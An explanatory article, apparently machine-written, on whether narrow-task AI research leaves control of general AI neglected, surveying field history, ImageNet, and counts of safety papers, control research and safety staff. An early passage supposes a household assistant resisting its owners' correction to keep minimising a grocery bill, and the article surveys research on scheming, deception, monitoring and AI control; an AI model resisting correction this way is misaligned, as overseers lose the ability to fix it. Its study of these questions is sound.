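# Whether AI research on narrow tasks leaves the control of general AI neglected

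## The claim, its terms and how AI research came to be divided into tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. For most of the field's history, researchers have split that aim into separate tasks, such as recognising speech, playing chess or finding faces in photographs. In the early 2010s, several AI researchers and philosophers saw a danger in this division. They said that most of the field was building tools for specific applications, and that almost nobody was studying how to control a machine with the general abilities of a person.

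The claim that AI research on narrow tasks leaves the control of general AI neglected combines several claims about what researchers work on, how many of them work on control, whether the focus on narrow tasks causes the neglect, and how much work on control would be enough. People easily confuse these claims, partly because the terms are ambiguous.

### The terms

A *narrow task* is a single, well-defined job for an AI system, such as filtering spam. A spam filter marks each incoming message as junk or lets it through, but it cannot draft a reply, however well it filters. The owner of the inbox soon finds out whether the filter was right.

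*Machine vision*, or computer vision, means getting computers to extract information from images or video, as the camera at a car park barrier does when it reads a number plate. Its many narrow tasks include locating objects, tracking them and judging how far away they are. A machine could be good at all of them and still be a long way from thinking like a person. Darwiche (2017), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened an essay on the recent successes of neural networks with Judea Pearl's remark that eagles and snakes see better than anything in the laboratory, but neither has ever built a telescope.

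*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and perform most cognitive tasks that people can, rather than only one kind. For example, a hotel receptionist can learn a new booking system in an afternoon, calm a guest who has lost a passport, spot an invoice that does not add up and help a child with fractions at home, without having been trained separately for each task.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) collects several tests that researchers have proposed for a machine with this ability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that works on controlling such machines; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) One test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and another requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The most demanding is the employment test, proposed by Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of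 the field's early leaders. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He meant ordinary jobs, and his list in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) includes receptionists and housekeeping cleaners.

The *control problem* is how to make sure that an AI at least as capable as people does what its makers intend and stays correctable. Suppose a family tells a highly capable household assistant to keep the grocery bill as low as possible. It could do this by letting everyone go hungry. When the parents notice, they will want to change the instruction, but the assistant would have a reason to stop them, because the new instruction would raise the bill it was told to minimise.

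Writing better instructions is harder than it sounds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained why to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was looking into the social effects of AI (*A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). One approach is to write down a utility function, a rule that ranks every outcome, but the top-ranked outcome may be one nobody would accept. The other is to teach the machine by reward, but somebody still has to define when to give the reward, and a bad definition does the same damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, applies to both approaches.

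Much of the work on making AI safe does not address the control problem. *Broad safety research* covers all work on preventing harm from AI, including whether a lending program treats applicants fairly and whether a vision system still works in fog. *Control research* is the part that bears directly on the control problem. It includes a small specialty called *AI control*, in which researchers design safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned, that is, even if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Capabilities research* is work whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more.

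### What Dietterich and Russell told GiveWell

Two months after the Russell interview, GiveWell spoke to Tom Dietterich, who directed intelligent systems research at Oregon State University. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records his view that most mainstream AI research focused on building specific tools for specific applications, although most AI researchers thought a general intelligence possible. Russell had similarly said that most experts were working on problems relevant to the near future, and that there was little research on AI risks. Both documents summarize the major points in the words of GiveWell's staff, so they should not be quoted as the professors' own words.

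The two remarks overlap less than they seem to, because one is about how narrow a tool's application is and the other is about how soon a problem will arise. Most AI work in 2014 was both narrow and near-term, but a company that plans to release a general system next spring faces a near-future problem that isn't narrow.

In GiveWell's summary, Dietterich's remark about specialised work is part of a discussion of whether general intelligence is possible and whether anyone would pay for it. He saw much less economic incentive to automate what people already do well. He did not blame specialised work for any shortage of control research. On safety, he made the separate point that funding agencies cared more about improving the basic capabilities of AI systems, even though the AI community accepted safety as a legitimate subject. Russell, however, thought the risks already deserved attention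 and gave the near-term focus of AI research as one of several reasons for the inattention to them. Bostrom put the number of people working on the control problem at six.

Put together, the claim contains four propositions:

1. Most AI researchers work on narrow tasks.
2. Little work addresses the control problem.
3. The concentration on narrow tasks explains why so little work addresses control.
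4. The shortfall is *neglect*, meaning that the control problem gets less effort than it warrants.

Someone could accept the first two, which are matters of counting, and reject the others. Researchers might avoid the control problem because it sounds like science fiction or because nobody funds it, in which case they would still avoid it even if they all switched to general systems. A small research effort also isn't necessarily neglect. Hardly anyone studies how to move the Earth before the Sun expands, for example, and this has done no harm so far.

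### From one ambition to many subfields

The founders of AI wanted to build machines with general abilities, not specialised tools. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) and three co-authors requested funding to bring ten people together for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in the summer of 1956.

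The question of control also came up early. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would be the last invention they would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, 2010).

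The equipment of the time limited researchers to more modest work. In the early 1960s, according to a 2018 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (*The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*), anyone who wanted to test a vision program had to take a photograph on film, print it, fix the print to a rotating drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Chess moves and logic puzzles needed only a keyboard and a printer. So researchers worked on games, on proving theorems and on "blocks world", a simulated scene of wooden blocks that served as the main test bed for decades. Brooks writes that they expected the lessons to carry over to human-level intelligence and had no interest in blocks for their own sake.

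The lessons mostly did not carry over, and funding fell. British funding shrank first, after the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report on the field in 1973. US funding fell after a boom in the early 1980s, when companies and government agencies had wildly inflated hopes for AI. At the field's national convention in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned colleagues of a coming "AI winter". Nilsson reports that between 1987 and 1989 the budget of DARPA, the US defence research agency, for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme was cut by about a third, from $47 million to $31 million. Several AI companies closed. Nilsson also reports that membership of the main professional society dropped through the late 1980s and had settled at between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996.

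The cuts were uneven, and in those years Carnegie Mellon University got more money for understanding speech and for autonomous vehicles. Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who ran the relevant DARPA office from 1987 to 1989, thought AI's history consisted of limited successes in particular areas, each followed by failure to reach the broader goal. He expected faster progress wherever classical scientific and algorithmic techniques applied. His example was a very narrow task, working out whether objects of known shape can move past obstacles of known shape without a collision.

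By Nilsson's account, researchers did more work on "weak" AI, which helps people with their tasks, and less on "strong" AI, which would match people. Many grew content with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, office software and other large systems. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) complained of a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with highly specialised competence, and predicted a swing back. He was still making the case ten years later in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, where he argued that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted researchers to start with a system that had few built-in abilities but could learn, so that people could teach it any of thousands of jobs, rather than build a special-purpose system for each job.

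In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) took their working goal from that passage of Nilsson's and judged that the field had "largely settled for" narrow AI. Their examples were two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier would have got right. Adams and colleagues were campaigning for research on general intelligence, so they had a motive to describe the mainstream as narrow. Dietterich, who was not campaigning for it, described the mainstream in much the same way two years later.

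By then the division was supported by institutions. Brooks writes that once a group of researchers had a common set of problems, they would often leave the mainstream and found their own journals and conferences, where the reviewers knew the history of those problems. He helped start two such groups and estimates that there were at least twenty or thirty more. In a 1996 survey of AI, the computer scientist Jon Doyle and others divided the field into a numbered list of ten areas, ending with multiagent systems, cognitive modelling and mathematical foundations.

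Computer vision became one of the largest of these communities. Brooks wrote in 2018 that it had thousands of researchers and half a dozen major journals, and had held four or more major conferences a year for over thirty-five years. One of those journals, which he co-founded in 1987, had published 2,080 articles. The journal devoted to artificial general intelligence had published 47 in about ten years.

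Brooks would object to the conclusion Nilsson drew from this. He thought that every AI researcher ultimately wanted to achieve full human intelligence, however narrow their results looked, and that the people who advertised themselves as working on "AGI" were a small group that had achieved little. Nilsson reports that two established AI researchers, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, rejected human-level AI as a goal altogether, though Brooks may well be right about most of the others. But the first proposition concerns what researchers work on, and someone can spend thirty years on the geometry of images while hoping that the work will eventually lead to full human intelligence.

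### How a dataset and a score make a task

Journals and conferences hold a subfield together, but researchers have relied on benchmarks to get hundreds of strangers working on exactly the same problem. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a rule for scoring. The most famous one in machine vision is ImageNet.

The original aim of computer vision was to make computers see. Researchers can't work on that directly because they can't tell from week to week whether they are making progress, so they have to pick a part of seeing that other people can check. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who released ImageNet in 2009, chose the task of naming objects in photographs. They gathered millions of pictures from the web and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

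For the yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, the organisers narrowed the job further. They chose 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, and gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train a program on. They withheld the labels for a separate set of test photographs, about 100,000 in most years, so that no team could tune its program to the answers.

Then they needed a number. Photographs often contain several things, and a program that says "table" when the label is "teapot" may have a point. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only when none of the five matched the label:

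top-5 error rate = test photographs with no matching guess ÷ all test photographs

A program that misses 15,300 pictures out of 100,000 scores 15.3%.

With that formula in place, the goal of making computers see had become getting below last year's error rate. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26%. By 2015 the winners were under 4%, better than the 5% or so that a practised human volunteer had managed on a sample of the test.

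Researchers liked working this way because a doctoral student could contribute with a downloaded dataset and a couple of graphics cards, a reviewer could compare two papers at a glance, and rival schools no longer had to agree on what seeing is. But they overlooked whatever the score did not measure. A program can label a kettle correctly, for example, without detecting that the toddler underneath it is about to pull the cord.

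General intelligence is hard to treat this way. Adams and colleagues thought it practically impossible to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of it, so they used Nilsson's broad goal instead. The employment test produces a number, the share of paid jobs that machines can do, but no laboratory could recompute that share after every change to its code. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, asked which tests help researchers make progress, and found some of the right attributes in Turing's test, where a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation.

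The control problem was in an even worse position. In 2014 there was no dataset of machines more capable than their makers, and no score for whether such a machine would accept correction. This makes the third proposition somewhat plausible, since a field that judges progress by error rates will drift toward questions where it can measure them. It also suggests a rival explanation, that control was neglected because it is hard to measure. The missing score would have deterred researchers working on general systems as much as those working on vision, and the focus on narrow tasks would be another result of the same preference for measurable questions.

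Research on a narrow task can also produce a general method. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter from a 2021 Stanford study, gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go, but the method DeepMind used to produce it was general. Similarly, the methods behind the neural networks in the ImageNet contest later contributed to far more general systems.

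In 2021 the AI100 panel still described all state-of-the-art AI applications as narrow. Five years later the leading systems are *general-purpose models*, which are single trained systems, such as large language models, that people use for many different tasks. The same model writes software, answers questions about a photograph and proves theorems. The people who build these models are not making specific tools for specific applications, though others in the field may be. Anyone who wants to repeat the 2014 claim therefore needs new counts of the papers, the people and the money.

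## What AI papers are about: single tasks, safety and control

Papers are easier to count than people or money, because public databases hold the titles and abstracts of millions of them. Counting papers is a rough way to test the first two propositions, that most AI researchers work on narrow tasks and that little work addresses the control problem. It is rough because no database has a heading for "narrow task" or "control problem", so anyone counting has to use the closest headings.

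### Machine vision and other subjects

The most recent figures on subjects come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The institute used a program to assign subject labels to about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024, the latest year in its data. Machine learning had the largest share of the labels, at 37%, followed by computer vision at 22.4%.

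The 22.4% is easy to misread as a share of papers. The average publication got about two labels, and 118,490 publications got the one for vision:

share of AI publications about computer vision = 118,490 ÷ 257,890 ≈ 46%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gets a lower figure from a different database. Its tables for 2019 to 2024 list each country's number of articles and share of the world total. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 201,008 computer vision articles, or 35% of the world total, which implies about 570,000 vision articles worldwide. The same calculation gives about 1.85 million articles for AI as a whole, so vision's share is about 31%.

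That share has hardly moved. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, vision accounted for 32%, robotics 15% and language processing 11%. About a tenth of AI articles are now on medical uses, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

The two organisations disagree even more about other subjects. Robotics makes up 15% of AI research in ETO's older figures but about 2% in Stanford HAI's, and a collapse in robotics research does not explain the difference. So either figure for vision could also be far off.

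A vision label is also a weaker sign of narrow work than it used to be, because papers on how general-purpose models answer questions about pictures may get that label too. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, the leading subjects through 2022 were purely visual, such as detecting objects in three dimensions. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) records about 70 CVPR papers in 2025 on models that combine vision with language, up from almost none in 2020.

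Seventy papers is a small number compared with the 2,871 that CVPR accepted in 2025, but this analysis divides subjects so finely that 124 papers over nine years were enough for second place. *Vision Language Models* (2025) sorts 26,104 abstracts from CVPR and two general conferences into broader categories. It concludes that classic work on perception remains active, but that a large fraction of papers now centres on training with several kinds of data, general-purpose reasoning or generation, and efficiency.

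Research on large language models seems to have grown alongside computer vision without replacing it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) includes a ranking of the top 1,000 terms in computer science. "Large language models" is absent from the ranking for 2015 and 21st for 2025, while "computer vision" fell only from 32nd to 36th.

Counting the papers on general-purpose models tests the first proposition more directly. Stanford HAI's program labelled 34,210 publications from 2024, about 13%, as "generative AI". ETO found more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, about 7% of the AI total, and yearly output grew almost tenfold over the period. Both counts include papers that apply a general model to a single job, such as summarising hospital discharge letters, and the generative AI label also covers systems that only make pictures. The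 classification programs will also have missed some relevant papers.

Even so, most AI papers in 2024 were probably not about general-purpose models, because the true share would have to be nearly four times the 13% estimate to be a majority. This doesn't quite establish the first proposition, since some of the remaining papers describe methods that suit many tasks, such as a faster way to train any neural network, and nobody has separated those from the narrow work. The share is also growing so fast that it will be higher than 13% in 2026.

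### How researchers count safety papers

The second proposition requires a count of safety papers, and then of the smaller number that bear on control. Every such count ends in a division:

safety share = papers marked as safety ÷ all papers examined

Before dividing, somebody has to define safety, find a way to mark thousands of papers and decide which papers to examine.

The definition of AI safety causes the most argument. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, called the term a "fuzzy catch-all" and searched for research in three areas. One was robustness, which includes work showing that a few small stickers can make a program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They found eight groups of papers linked by citations, containing 15,197 papers in all. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with inputs designed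 to fool a program. Such research might prevent a fatal crash, but it is not about the control problem, because a program that reads signs doesn't make plans that it could defend against its makers.

ETO would count the paper about the stickers as safety research, which it defines as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, testing, monitoring and alignment with human intentions. It excludes general improvements in accuracy, most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and research agendas. Articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work are less likely to qualify. People who write about machines that do not yet exist often write such articles, so even this broad definition may miss some work on control.

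*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field of AI safety. In its view, it is unfortunate that safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, because this hides how much their work has in common with research on bias, misinformation and privacy. The paper may be right about how the field should see itself, but someone who wants to know whether anybody is studying the control of general AI still needs a narrower count.

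Software has to label the papers, because a million abstracts are too many for people to read. The simplest method is a keyword search, but Toner and Acharya had to leave out "distributional shift", a standard safety problem, because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then chose simple rules for finding safety articles, keeping a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it selected were about safety. They applied these rules to a larger set and trained a classifier on the result. In newer counts, a language model follows written instructions to classify each paper by its title and abstract.

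The choice of papers can change the result just as much. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that among academic papers on generative AI alone, 438 of 3,140, or 14%, concerned safety and reliability.

### ETO's estimates for AI research as a whole

In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that safety made up only about 2% of AI research, or about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Yearly output of safety articles grew 315% over that period. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety accounted for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published from 2017 to 2021 and for 1% of Chinese papers. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of AI research.

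ETO's current tables cover 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author (21% of the total) and 6,772 with a Chinese author (12%). These shares imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide.

| 2019–2024 | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 1,850,000 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |

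The rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks, since ETO's rounded totals for 2017 to 2022 (30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles) come to 2.5%. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both China (365% against 119%) and the United States (66% against 35%). Even so, researchers published about ten articles on computer vision for every one on safety.

ETO describes all these numbers as estimates and says that its classifier produces false positives. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the data cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and exclude research that companies or armed forces don't publish. The language limit makes the figures for China especially doubtful. Stanford HAI counted papers at six AI conferences on "responsible AI", which includes safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. It found 322 from China and 788 from the United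 States in 2024, then 812 from China and 394 from the United States in 2025. American output is unlikely to have halved in a year when the total rose by 19%, so part of the swing may be an artifact of the data.

None of these figures covers control research alone. ETO's total, for example, includes both articles on biased lending and articles on whether a capable model would let people shut it down.

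### Safety papers at three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) gives a stricter count, covering all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general conferences on machine learning. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper by its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on risks from the most advanced models and from misalignment, with separate classes for reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

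| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which came too late for the count. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so the omission probably makes little difference to the percentage. The 2025 figure is close to the 6.4% that *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found at ten conferences.

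The share grew about twenty-fivefold in seven years, though part of that growth comes from the definition used. Stanford HAI counted papers by keyword and found that responsible AI papers had stayed at around 8% of the total at the general conferences since 2019. It found 162 papers from 2019 in the narrower category of security and safety at its six conferences, while the stricter count has nine at three conferences. The extra conferences can hardly explain all of that difference. Researchers in 2019 were already publishing on how to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures, and a definition designed around today's most advanced models probably excludes most of that work. By 2025 the two counts were much closer, at 641 and 744. The stricter count's rise from 101 papers in 2023 to 999 in 2026 is much harder to attribute to its definition.

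Most of these papers came from people with no visible connection to the established safety organisations. The count included a search of the full texts for a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders, which found a connection in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had one. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, excluding 45 papers whose texts could not be retrieved. The share for all the years before 2026 combined was about a third, so the fall does not depend only on the nine papers from 2019, which are too few for a meaningful percentage.

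The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, because it covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. The safety organisations have published more each year, but everyone else's output has grown faster. This is probably partly because ordinary machine learning researchers have taken up safety, and partly because the definition now covers subjects they would have studied anyway.

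### How many safety papers concern control

The same language model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | What goes on inside a trained model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training a model to behave as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to make a model fail |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses |
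| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other barriers to harmful use |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Judging AI work that people cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing whether a model could do serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching what a model does in use |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from several AI systems acting together |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that mislead people or hide their aims |
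| Agent foundations | 27 | Theory of systems that pursue goals |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules for developing and using AI |
| AI control | 9 | Safeguards meant to work on misaligned models |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | How AI may develop and how to prepare |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models made to misbehave so that people can study them |
| Biorisk | 3 | AI and biological threats |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests of their own |

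To estimate how much of this is control research, one can start with the subjects that deal most directly with supervising a capable and possibly untrustworthy model. These are scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming, AI control and model organisms:

164 + 55 + 53 + 34 + 9 + 5 = 320 papers

320 ÷ 55,794 ≈ 0.6%

That is about one paper in 174. Small changes to the list, such as adding agent foundations or dropping dangerous-capability evaluations on the grounds that they reveal a danger without controlling it, would leave the share between 0.5% and 0.6%. The two largest subjects affect the share far more.

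| Subjects treated as control research | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| The six subjects | 320 | 0.6% |
| The six and alignment training | 777 | 1.4% |
| The six and interpretability | 977 | 1.8% |
| The six and both of these | 1,434 | 2.6% |

Two arguments support leaving out alignment training, even though half of the control problem is getting an AI to do what its makers intend. First, much of this training relies on people rating a model's answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad, and the control problem concerns systems at least as capable as their makers. Second, the training also makes a chatbot more pleasant and easier to sell, so companies would pay for it even if nobody worried about control.

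Interpretability research is just as hard to classify. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, they would have solved much of the control problem. But interpretability research also includes papers that explain how a small network adds two numbers. Probably some, but not all, of the 657 interpretability papers should count as work on control, and nobody has gone through them to find out how many.

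These percentages cover eight years, during which the field changed a lot. If the six subjects made up the same 14% of safety papers in 2026 as they did overall, they were about 1.1% of all papers accepted that year. The true figure could be higher, because several of the subjects, including monitoring and scheming, had almost no papers at first.

The subject counts are also less reliable than the totals. Silva's larger set of papers, which stops at 2025, has only 161 on the same six subjects, or 0.2%. The second proposition still holds, at least for published papers. Control research makes up between 0.2% and 2.6% of them, depending on who is counting and what they include.

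### Why the totals differ so much

ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles, while the conference count has 2,328. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 safety papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude pick out those clearly about safety.

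Different definitions seem the obvious explanation, but they account for less of the gap than the number of papers examined. From 2019 to 2024, the years that ETO covers, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 were on safety. ETO's total for those years is almost a hundred times larger:

56,000 ÷ 585 ≈ 59 × 1.6

The factor of 59 comes from the number of papers, because ETO searched about 1.85 million articles. The factor of 1.6 comes from the share of papers each source classed as safety, which was 3.0% for ETO and 1.9% at the conferences. The definition of safety may matter somewhat more than the factor of 1.6 suggests, because the conferences are not a random sample of AI research. Stanford HAI's broad keywords catch about 8% of the conference papers, well above ETO's 3% for the field at large.

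So dividing a total from one source by a denominator from another gives a meaningless percentage. The similarity between ETO's 3% and the conference count's 4.2% doesn't confirm either figure, because they measure different things over different years.

### What paper counts leave out

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* stresses that a large part of safety research never reaches these conferences, appearing instead as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. The paper presents its count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the safety field. This matters most for the smallest subjects. Nine conference papers on AI control could mean that hardly anyone works on it, or that the people who do prefer to publish elsewhere.

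Databases that rely on citations also miss some research. When the compiler of the Claude database announced it on a forum, a reader suggested adding work from two websites where interpretability researchers publish directly. The compiler found that the database lacked two articles from one site and had nothing from the other. Arb Research includes blog posts in its 2025 review of technical safety work, but acknowledges that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems" and misses what circulates in private documents and chat groups.

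Counting this hidden work would not necessarily raise safety's share. Companies also keep plenty of capabilities research private, and the missing papers may be no more likely to be about safety than the visible ones. Control research is more likely to be undercounted, because the people who work on it make heavy use of forums and reports.

Counts also give a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that most of the papers in its database were not substantive, and that academics wrote them to build careers rather than to lower the odds of a catastrophe. Its compiler was a former trader who had come to the field about a month earlier, so this verdict needn't carry much weight. But the conference count acknowledges that it could not score papers by their relevance to extreme risks, because language models did this badly and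 even people sometimes contradicted each other. Its total may therefore include papers with only a vague connection to such risks.

In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Citations measure how useful other researchers find a paper, and they may find a paper on doctored road signs very useful even if it brings them no closer to controlling a general intelligence. A count of papers also doesn't measure how much work went into each one, so a student's summer project counts the same as a year's work by twenty people.

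## People and money devoted to the control problem

The number of people working on a problem is a better guide to effort than the number of papers. In a 2014 interview, when his book *Superintelligence* was new, Nick Bostrom said there were "maybe six people working full time" on the control problem, according to Miles in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Bostrom did not name them or explain who qualified.

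The field received little money, which is consistent with its being very small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives budget figures for two institutes. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The Oxford institute studied threats to humanity in general, so only part of its money went to AI. In 2015, Elon Musk donated $10 million for AI safety research, more than four times the two budgets combined.

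The figure of six may still be a little low. Someone who was in the field in 2015 guessed from memory that at most 30 people were then researching extreme risks from AI.

### A count of safety staff in 2025

The most detailed public count appeared on an online forum in September 2025. Its author looked for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and summarises what it finds, and then visited their websites. Each staff estimate was what the author called an intuitive guess, based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The estimates were in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it.

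| FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | about 300 | 620 |
| Non-technical safety work | about 100 | 489 |
| Total | about 400 | 1,109 |

The 620 technical staff worked at 68 organisations. The non-technical staff worked on policy, governance and advocacy at another 45. The largest of these was the European AI Office, with 50 staff. A reader noticed that one technical organisation was listed twice, and a revised count has 604 technical FTEs.

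Much of this technical work falls outside control research as Bostrom would have understood it. The list includes security companies, people who run training programmes and people who study how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules. About 120 of the staff were at organisations listed under interpretability and 100 at organisations that test models, but only 11 were at the two organisations listed under AI control.

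The author also fitted a curve to the technical figures and found growth of 21% a year since 2010. This is probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always had its 2025 staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The listed organisations that existed in 2014 add up to 56 people, at a time when Bostrom could think of six. The author has agreed that the estimates for those years are too high.

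The total rose from 300 in 2022 to 620 in 2025, or 27% a year. Some of that increase comes from better searching, since the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

It is tempting to start from Bostrom's number instead:

annual growth from 2014 to 2025 = (620 ÷ 6)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 52%

This rate is unreliable because Bostrom was talking only about the control problem, while the 620 people do all kinds of technical safety work. It also falls to 35% if the starting point is the other recollection, 30 people in 2015. The field has clearly grown a great deal, but nobody knows how fast the part concerned with control has grown.

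### Who the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the count measures only how many people work at safety organisations. It missed many academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The list included 10 technical staff at the Berkeley centre, but the researcher estimated that there were about 18.

The author agreed with the main point. The count would leave out someone who spends half the week on new alignment methods and half on ordinary language model research. The author considered adding an "other" category for such people.

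The list also overcounted some staff. It counted 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the governance of very advanced AI. The author replied that the figures for broad institutes were guesses at how many of their staff did relevant work, and that some were probably too high.

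Another reader noticed that the 2025 count had raised the estimates for earlier years, which suggested that the author kept finding people who had already been in the field. If that pattern continued, the reader argued, the true total would be 50% to 100% higher, or between 930 and 1,240 technical staff. The author thought the change in method explained some of the pattern.

Conference papers also suggest that academics are a significant part of the safety workforce. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. About 6% of the papers at the leading machine learning conferences that year were on safety. If those papers had the usual number of authors, around 1,600 people helped write a safety paper for NeurIPS alone. Most of them probably spent only part of the year on it, so they amount to far fewer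 than 1,600 FTEs.

The count also seems low for the companies. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 people focused on AI safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI.

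Fifteen and 200 can't both be right for the same kind of work, even allowing for six months of hiring. The author of the forum count looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Mentat complains that Olson's total has no clear definition of safety, so it may include people who handle everyday misuse of a chatbot. Replacing the forum count's company figures with Olson's gives a generous total:

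620 − 85 + 373 = 908

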